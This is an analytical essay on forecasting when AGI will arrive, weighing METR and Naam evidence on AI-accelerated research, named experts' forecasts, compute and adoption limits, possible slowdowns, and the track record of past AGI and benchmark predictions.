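METR and Naam measured different companies, so both could be right because Anthropic is ahead. They could also both be right about a single company, because METR estimates how fast research moves when people and AI work together, while Naam estimates how much AI can do without help. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

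An invented example shows how much an assistant with a short horizon can help. A researcher splits her work into 16-minute pieces and gives each to an AI that succeeds 80% of the time. Writing the request and checking the result takes her three minutes, and when the AI fails, she does the piece herself. Each piece takes her 3 + 0.2 × 16, or 6.2 minutes on average, so she works about 2.6 times as fast. If she can split up only half of her work like this, she works about 1.4 times as fast overall.

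The researcher in this example is still necessary because she decides what to work on, divides it up and notices the mistakes. To replace her, the AI would need to be reliable over much longer stretches of work, an ability Naam finds lacking. Naam's result is compatible with AI already speeding researchers up, but METR's result can't show by itself that AI will soon replace them.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

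METR saw no significant obstacle to progress over the next 12 months from limits on algorithms, compute or data. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. After that, the pace depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of each improvement. A paper by Cunningham and colleagues models this feedback, and METR's Notes include a commentary on it by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham.

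Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software multiplies the amount of research done each month by a, and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by b. The next doubling then takes b/a times as long as the last. If a is greater than b, each doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates without extra people or computers. If b is greater, the acceleration fades unless companies keep adding both.

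Small differences between a and b have large effects over a decade. Say the first doubling takes six months and b is 1.8. If a is 2, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and ten doublings take a little over three years. If a is 1.5, perhaps because experiments have to wait for scarce computing power, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 13 years.

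The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. Even if a were smaller than b, a sudden increase in AI's help would raise the pace for a while before harder problems slowed it again. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, as expected if a is larger, but a few months of data can't rule out another temporary rise.

### From company data to ten-year odds

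If the faster pace lasts, AGI within ten years becomes much more likely. If a forecaster thinks AGI needs 20 more years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, then at 1.9 times that pace the wait is 10.5 years, which makes AGI within ten years close to an even chance. At 1.4 times, METR's figure for all developers, the wait is 14 years, and at 1.1 times it is 18. The calculation assumes that AGI depends on the abilities the index measures, most of which software or another AI model can grade. METR doesn't claim to know whether progress on vaguer tasks has sped up as much. A forecaster who already expected AI to speed up research should move her date by less, because her original forecast included some of the acceleration.

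Naam's figures start much lower, but they don't rule out AGI within ten years. The table starts from 16 minutes at 80% success in October 2026 and shows when AI would complete longer pieces of real research work at the same success rate.

| The horizon doubles every | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2029 | early 2031 |
| 7 months | March 2032 | spring 2034 |
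| 12 months | early 2036 | 2039 |

AI would be able to do year-long tasks by the end of 2036 if its time horizon on real work doubled at least every nine and a half months. METR's original benchmark trend was faster, doubling every seven months, so AGI within ten years could still be likely even if Naam is right about the present real-world horizon. If he is also right that real-world horizons grow much more slowly than benchmark ones, AGI within ten years would be possible but not likely, unless automated research later sped up progress.

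If OpenAI keeps publishing its series, the difference between these growth rates should be visible within a year. By October 2027, the 80% figure would reach about two hours if it doubles every four months, 52 minutes if it doubles every seven months, and 32 minutes if it doubles every year.

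## Named experts and their reasons for shorter or longer forecasts

Experts who have read the same reports from inside AI companies still disagree about the next few years, though often by less than you would expect from their headline dates. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20%. They agreed that the gap wasn't huge and that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

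The table lists nine forecasts. Its last column judges the event each person named, which in several rows is easier than AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Date given | By late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 | likely |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 | likely |
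| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% by the end of 2027 | November 2026 | likely |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI research with no human involvement | at least 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | likely |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | just under 30% by the end of 2028 | April 2026 | likely |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | early 2027 | 2025 | likely |
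| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI | AGI | about ten years away | October 2025 | borderline |
| Toby Ord, Oxford | Transformative AI | median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to over 100 years | July 2026 | possible (about 45%) |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | median 2040 | November 2026 | possible (about 40%) |

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave a one-in-three chance for the first year in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He named no ten-year probability, but his answer strongly suggests one above 50%, because the total stays below half only if the risk over the following nine years averages about 3% or less per year. Erdil's 40% combines two numbers he published, a 10–20% chance of an explosion in AI progress within three years and a median of 2040. If his "full automation" includes physical work, his chance of AGI is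 higher than 40%.

Clark, Greenblatt and Mowshowitz forecast automated AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) forecasts a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and he says he holds this view reluctantly. Barring a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher had appeared by the end of 2028. On these forecasts, AGI by 2036 is likely only if it follows automated research within several years.

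Five of the nine forecasts predate November 2026. The oldest is Amodei's, which is his company's forecast. Greenblatt (2025) reported that Anthropic officially expected powerful AI by early 2027, now only months away, and Greenblatt thought this was unlikely to be right. Commercial interest may influence forecasts from Anthropic's leaders, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since Erdil also works for a leading AI company and has the latest median in the table.

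The table includes few sceptics, partly because few of them publish dates with probabilities. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* observes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and rarely update the ones they do make. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of large language models, mostly argue that these models are the wrong route to AGI, an argument that doesn't imply a date.

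### Which way the forecasts have moved

FutureSearch tracks the AGI forecasts of 13 people, along with its own and Metaculus's. Most of these people had been moving their dates earlier since 2023, before forecasts swung later in 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. In 2025, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. The tracker's author admits that the shared definition of AGI is a stretch for some of these people, so the direction of a change is more reliable than its size.

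Greenblatt's forecasts for a single event also moved back and forth. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) records that in January 2025 he gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029. By August he had lowered it to 15%, partly because he saw only a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the time horizon to double every 96 days. In April 2026, after several models in a row had beaten his expectations, he raised it to nearly 30%. In August 2025 he gave a 45% chance by the start of 2033, so his probability for late 2036 is almost certainly above 50%.

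The April figure is probably out of date too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Responding to the November evidence, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that transformative events may be months away, though he stressed that nothing is certain.

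Forecasts that keep moving in one direction suggest that forecasters react too slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within ten years a 45% chance today, but thinks next year's evidence has an 80% chance of raising her estimate to 60% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 30%. Her expected estimate next year is 54%, so she should already say 54%. FutureSearch's author noticed that he could guess the direction of his own next revision, and took this as a reason to revise at once.

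Some changes in forecasts come from social influence. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate, admits that his forecast depends heavily on whom he spoke to last. After talking with certain sceptics, he puts his median for superintelligence decades away, and talking with Kokotajlo shortens it. When ten such people shorten their forecasts in the same month, they may be responding to one report and to one another, which would be weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

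### Whether automated research will compound

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can accelerate its own development with the computers and data that companies already have. In the scenario they discussed, better AI uses a fixed amount of computing power more efficiently, which produces still better AI, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the current evidence can't support more than a 10–20% chance of this within three years. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration would probably follow once AI research is fully automated.

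Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that better models increase the supply of labour much more than he had thought. They changed his mind much less about whether extra labour can keep raising total effort when the number of computers stays fixed. A near-doubling of the pace rules out the view that computing power already tightly limits research, but it could still do so later.

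A limit on the pace of research could stay hidden until later. Suppose, for illustration, that experiments nobody can hurry take up a fifth of the time it takes to make progress. If AI makes everything else 2.7 times as fast, the overall pace doubles, roughly as METR found. But even infinitely fast researchers would make the overall pace only five times as fast. That cap would prevent ten years of progress in six months but not AGI within ten years, because someone who thinks AGI needs 20 more years at the old pace would expect it in about four once research was fully automated. Compute bottlenecks are therefore a much better argument against superintelligence in 2027 than against AGI by 2036.

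Davidson mentions that progress could also slow if some improvements to algorithms work only in larger training runs. Researchers limited to today's computers would then never find those improvements, however many AI assistants they had.

Davidson also answers people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up. If research labour didn't grow much, he argues, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which also makes the loop stronger. This answer is incomplete, because faster growth in staff or in computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration without strengthening the loop. In a version published six days later, Davidson added that his argument takes METR's report at face value.

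Christiano starts his case for compounding with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes his claim that AI produced a surge of mathematical advances in October that surpassed those of the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He concedes that it is messier and depends more on computing power, but points out that companies are also investing far more in automating it. The comparison is suggestive, but mathematics is the most favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while testing an idea for training a better model may require training one.

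### Learning on the job

Current models mostly can't learn on the job the way a new employee does. She is often of little use in her first month and valuable in her sixth, because she remembers what went wrong and picks up how the office works. Patel (2025) wrote in June that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast with language models, and that the experience had lengthened his forecasts. He thought big companies had been slow to transform their work because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were too conservative.

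In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on the companies' behaviour. He pointed out that a supply chain of firms builds practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this effort would make no sense if a system that learns like a person were close, because that system would soon pick up Excel at work. The companies might still want the sales that an Excel-trained model brings in the meantime, but such heavy spending suggests that they weren't counting on having such a system within months.

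Kokotajlo replies that AI doesn't need to learn on the job before it automates research. Models trained on coding and experiments could take over AI development first, and would then find a way to make AI learn efficiently from experience. If he is right, a missing ability delays AGI only for as long as a much faster research effort takes to develop it. Christiano similarly argues that humans could have little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Patel's own view has also changed, and by November 2026 he told his guests that he had already set out why extreme superintelligence could arrive soon.

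Ord is less convinced that engineering can replace experience in every occupation. Reinforcement learning works well when a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and check each answer. He says an AI that learned to run a profitable café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Simulations and records from real businesses could reduce that number, but nobody knows by how much. Someone persuaded by Ord has little reason to forecast a later date for automated coding, because code is easy to check. But they would expect a longer wait between automated coding and AGI, and so a lower probability of AGI within ten years.

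### Messy work and reliability

Naam's finding that AI reliably completes only short pieces of real research is the best evidence that messy work is hard to automate, but OpenAI's own account of the same kind of work shows fast improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) roughly tripled in both groups in those seven months. If the odds kept growing at the same rates, agents would succeed at 80% of both kinds of task by about September 2027.

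That projection is in tension with the slow growth Naam reports in the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The two are based on different tasks and different periods, since Naam's comparison starts in June. Agents may be getting much better at long jobs that they still fail half the time, while persistent errors keep them from becoming dependable on short ones.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an unaided agent would finish it about 7% of the time.

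Greenblatt's experiments suggest that AI's weakness is judgement. In two large software projects described by Redwood Research, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work with little help. On a hard AI research task, it did the equivalent of a few days to just over a week of human work. In the software projects, it could write its own tests and correct the code until it passed, so bad decisions did little lasting harm. On the research task, it struggled to find good ideas and to choose which to pursue. Greenblatt thought in April that this kind of judgement was improving substantially more slowly than other abilities, and that AI was at least several years from matching the best human experts at it.

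Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote METR's November report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If so, better tests may not soon settle the argument between Naam and the AI Futures Project.

### Whether AGI needs new ideas

Some sceptics accept all the measured progress and still expect AGI to take a long time, because they think current systems lack an essential ability. One side in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves before attaching the word to it, whereas language models take their concepts from human text. On this view, a model could pass every exam and still be unable to originate the ideas that science depends on. Ord similarly points out that AI research has sometimes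 advanced through rare conceptual leaps, which current systems haven't shown they can make.

Greenblatt gives the best reply. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few new ideas, so very fast AI engineers could speed it up a great deal even with mediocre judgement. This leaves open whether such research leads all the way to AGI.

How much the missing ideas matter depends on how many there are. Suppose that researchers find essential ideas at random times, one every seven years on average, and that AGI arrives when they find the last one.

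| Ideas still missing | Chance of AGI within ten years | If AI doubles the rate of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 94% |
| Two | 42% | 78% |
| Three | 17% | 54% |

The seven years are invented, but someone can believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. If only one idea is missing, AGI within ten years is still likely. To be confident in a long forecast, someone has to believe that several ideas are missing or that discovery will be much slower, and also that AI won't help people find them. We can't work out from the field's history how many ideas remain. Ord notes that researchers have repeatedly thought they were on the last rung of the ladder and then found another above it.

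### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. Hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise work, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a more capable model removes few of these delays. Slow adoption could postpone mass unemployment by decades while hardly delaying the date when a laboratory has a system able to do the work.

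Firms may also be slow to adopt AI because the models can't do the job, as Patel's experience with his podcast tools suggests. In that case, slow adoption is evidence of limited capability. In his interview with Christiano, Patel similarly asked why AI revenue growth is slowing if METR is right that progress has doubled.

Where the tools work, people have adopted them quickly. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. They had reason to value their employer's product highly, and their employer doesn't charge them list prices. Still, automated AI research requires adoption by only a handful of companies whose staff build the tools, so slow adoption in hospitals and courts would do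 little to delay it.

### Growth in computing power after 2030

Much of AI's progress has come from larger training runs, and nobody can enlarge them at the recent pace indefinitely. In a hypothetical case, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026, and the computing power used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. If better chips provide 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 2.9-fold a year. The largest run would then cost about $67 billion in 2030 and $4.5 trillion in 2034, roughly Japan's annual economic output.

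Long before that, companies would run short of money, electricity or chips. Ord points out that part of the early growth came from shifting existing chip production to AI, which manufacturers can do only once, and that new factories take years to build. Human writing for training is limited too, since a year's new books and papers add little to what has already been collected. If spending levelled off and only chips kept improving, an increase in computing power that used to take one year would take about four.

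Progress would slow once computing power grew more slowly, unless better algorithms made up the difference. The yearly chance of AGI would therefore be high while computing power grows quickly and much lower afterwards. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both see an 8% chance of AGI in each year from 2027 to 2030, but one expects that rate to hold while the other expects it to drop to 2% when growth slows.

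| | 8% every year | 8% until 2030, then 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 28% | 28% |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 57% | 37% |
| Median | 2035 | 2048 |
| Ten-year chance in January 2031, if AGI hasn't arrived | 57% | 18% |

The two forecasters agree completely about the next four years, but one calls AGI within ten years likely and the other calls it only possible, and their medians are 13 years apart. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the forecaster who expects a slowdown would cut her ten-year probability from 37% to 18%. Someone who accepts her reasoning can expect to learn a lot by waiting.

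The year 2030 is the weakest part of the argument. BetaKit reports that Christiano agrees the current pace can't last forever, but sees no evidence of a slowdown within the next four years and thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely, which would cover the entire period that matters here. Automated research could also make up for slower growth in computing power by finding better algorithms, if finding them doesn't require larger training runs. So the argument is a good reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall eventually, but a poor reason to expect that fall at any particular date.

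### Deliberate slowdown as a condition

Several of the shortest forecasts, including Christiano's one-in-three chance and the 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues, apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Ord, by contrast, calls it a common mistake to forecast what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen. His dates may therefore differ from theirs partly because the forecasters are answering different questions.

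The condition is becoming less certain to hold. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks AI companies should immediately stop work on better algorithms. He wants them to resume only when they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while its makers were trying to hold it back. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay calling for a slower pace and proposing legislation. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text, as a measure that could help companies limit the rate of progress.

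None of this amounts to a lasting slowdown yet, and Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. How much a pause would change a forecast depends on how long the pause lasts. The next table shows the effect on a forecast with a five-year median and a constant hazard rate, assuming that a complete pause begins immediately and that progress then resumes at its old speed.

| Length of pause | Chance of AGI within one year | Chance within ten years |
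|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 75% |
| Six months | 7% | 73% |
| Two years | 0% | 67% |
| Five years | 0% | 50% |

A pause of a few months would greatly change forecasts for 2027 but barely affect the ten-year question. Governments or companies would have to stop progress for more than five years, or slow it for even longer, to change this forecaster's "likely" to "possible". Ord thinks a long moratorium could become easier to maintain as people got used to it. But computing power might accumulate during a pause, which would make progress afterward faster than before.

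Many people who publish short forecasts are also trying to slow AI development, which would make their forecasts wrong if they succeed. Christiano and Kokotajlo both use their dates to argue for holding AI back. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some commentators will say that everyone who warned of it has been discredited. He advises readers to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for life still being mostly normal in 2029. An uneventful 2027 should count somewhat against a person who gave upheaval a 50% chance, unless companies did slow down. If they did, nobody can grade a forecast that assumed they wouldn't.

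## How past forecasts turned out, and how to combine the present ones

Nobody has a good record of predicting AGI because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes, the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check a method. Every predicted date that has passed was too early, unless today's systems count as AGI, and the other forecasts are still open. Some forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked, however, and they show how far off well-informed people can be over a few years.

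### Sixty years of predictions

Sceptics often joke that AGI has always been 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. In 34 cases (36%), that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. They called the pattern among experts weak evidence for the joke. Many predictions were 50 years apart.

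They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the person's expected death.

The most damaging claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this claim to a misread spreadsheet, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought one column recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the statistician I. J. Good were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then repeated the analysis, sorting people by what they work on.

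| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts no longer look alike. The people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most likely to predict it within 10 to 25 years, probably for the same reason that safety researchers give early dates now.

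AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version of the collection, with duplicates and biased samples removed and 65 predictions left. People writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI. But the six who wrote before 1980 all expected a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Surveys also gave dates roughly ten years later than the predictions similar people volunteered in public. If that still holds, someone who follows AGI through interviews and essays will see earlier dates than the field as a whole expects.

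Forecasters could reasonably say "20 years" decade after decade if the chance of AGI arriving in the next year stayed the same for as long as it hadn't arrived. But if the chance had been 50% in every 20 years since 1950, there would have been only about a 7% chance of reaching late 2026 without AGI. So 20 years was probably too short for much of that time, but that doesn't show it is too short now.

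Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 already failed predictions looked much like the rest. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because only short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2050 can't be proved wrong yet. Even today, about half the predictions can't be checked, since the median date in the corrected collection is 2030.

The paper's explanation for poor predictions doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and predicting AGI involves neither repetition nor quick feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting when steady work will finish a project such as a video game, but poor at predicting when somebody will have an insight, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A trend forecast treats AGI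 as steady work. They would accept this only from a forecaster who had argued that AGI needs no new insight, and many forecasters in their collection hadn't.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasters some of the missing feedback by mixing questions about the distant future with others that would resolve within a few years. Over four months in 2022, 169 people took part, about half superforecasters and half experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in online groups of their own type. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to debate and forecast again. They rewarded people for accuracy and for written arguments that made others more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31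 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

One question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom would be to affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar wrote up the answers with the institute and gives these medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

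If the yearly chance of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't already, is constant between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' answers imply about a 7% chance by late 2036, which is too low to count as "possible". The five AI experts' answers imply about 22%.

The superforecasters' answers also depended on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the chance they had given that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as much as such AI would, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it as answered the Bostrom question. Even so, a careful reader could have taken either figure as the superforecasters' view of AGI.

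The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
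| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but perhaps only because they expected faster change in general. On climate technology, everyone was too optimistic, especially the experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

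Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The people who did best on the short-term questions didn't share a particular view about the long-term risks, so we can't use their scores to decide whose forecast for 2050 to trust.

We may learn little from the AGI question for 2030 either. If Bostrom affirms AGI by then, the result will favour the AI experts, who gave it 9%, over the superforecasters, who gave it 1%, by nine to one. If he doesn't, the result will only slightly favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% compared with the experts' 91%.

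### Cotra's forecast and *AI 2027*

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, looked too low within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recalls predicting on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (corrected from an initial 14.5), and Cotra raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

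She relied on a rule of thumb, two doublings a year, based on the whole period since 2019. Growth since 2024 pointed to about 43 hours by December, and growth in 2025 alone to about 54. She had the figures for a better forecast but gave the older ones too much weight. METR's measurement is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 19 tasks that take longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

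Yet the surprise didn't raise her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. By full automation she meant that a company could fire its entire technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. In January she had put the chance at 10%. Other forecasters told her that was a bit high, but after February she again thought it was about right. She still expected AI to lag in research judgement and creativity, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation that year.

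*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. A step that the scenario predicted for April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive in May 2028 at 65% of the predicted pace and in December 2027 at 75%.

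The average hides large differences, because some predictions were too high and others too low. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, while its revenue came to about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the SWE-bench score, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

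The forecasters also had to make choices when they graded themselves. They averaged by category, but across individual predictions the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the scenario's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the model behind the graph, they grew at 104% of the predicted pace.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

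In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant a system that could at least match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on its own for weeks, and run as millions of copies. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt notes that Anthropic sometimes wrote only that such systems "could" emerge by then, and he interprets the forecast as a chance of about 50%. His own estimate in autumn 2025 was 6%, although he thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

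His main reason was that the forecast required progress much faster than the trend. If the time-horizon trend continued, AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours with 50% success by the end of 2026, and he expected automated engineering to require a much longer time horizon. He also thought one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI.

To test the forecast early, he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to earlier milestones. By June 2026, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast and complete most engineering tasks that take a person two weeks. By December, it would have to take over research engineering almost completely. He expected AI to make engineers only about 1.75 times as fast by December and to manage tasks that take a person nearly a day.

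Events in 2026 have fallen somewhere between the two paths. METR found a bigger speed-up at Anthropic than Greenblatt had expected, but most of it came from AI assisting people, which doesn't suggest that the company is about to hand over its engineering to AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now gives a later date. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, though he was speaking only for himself.

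Greenblatt would call the original forecast clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. That result should reduce Anthropic's credibility, but not eliminate it. Suppose you now trust Anthropic's 50% forecast and Greenblatt's 6% equally. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, your trust in Anthropic's view should fall from 50% to about 35%, because Anthropic gave that outcome a 50% chance and Greenblatt gave it 94%. If powerful AI does arrive, your trust in Anthropic's view should rise to 89%.

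### What a missed benchmark says about AGI

Most benchmark forecasts since 2022 have underestimated how fast AI would improve, while every predicted date for AGI that has passed was too early. The same person can easily make both mistakes, by expecting AI to take longer to pass a test than it does and by overestimating how close to AGI a system that passes it is.

A hypothetical forecaster in 2022 expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and AGI to follow 15 years later, in 2050. AI reached that level in 2025, after three years instead of 13. If she expects the second stage to shorten in the same proportion, she should now predict AGI in about 2029. If she still expects it to take 15 years, she should predict 2040. If she decides that Olympiad problems were a poor sign of general ability, she can stay at 2050.

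The choice depends on why she was wrong. Her error applies to AGI too if AI research as a whole moves faster than she assumed, but mostly doesn't if companies trained their models heavily on problems of that kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release, partly because developers optimise for them and test questions leak into the training data.

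Large errors on a benchmark can also mean small errors in time. Cotra's change from 24 hours to 100 is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at the four-month rate. Her error in the rate matters more, because if horizons double every four months instead of seven, any milestone that depends on them arrives in 57% of the expected time. That is a strong reason to revise a date based on the trend, but it should barely change the forecast of someone who thinks AGI requires an idea that nobody has had.

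The tournament results suggest a similarly modest revision. For each of the four AI outcomes, the AI experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But they all followed from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise that favours the experts by about three to one. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now give the experts three quarters of the weight. On the tournament's AGI question, this raises the combined chance by late 2036 from about 15% to 18%.

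Benchmark errors are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI won't pass a particular test within a few years. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, and most of the people who made the errors concluded the same.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

If no record shows whose forecast is right, one response is the one Ord argues for in his Forethought essay: when well-informed people keep disagreeing, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years. To keep a narrow forecast, you would have to think an equally informed person is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than you do, but among equals this happens half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

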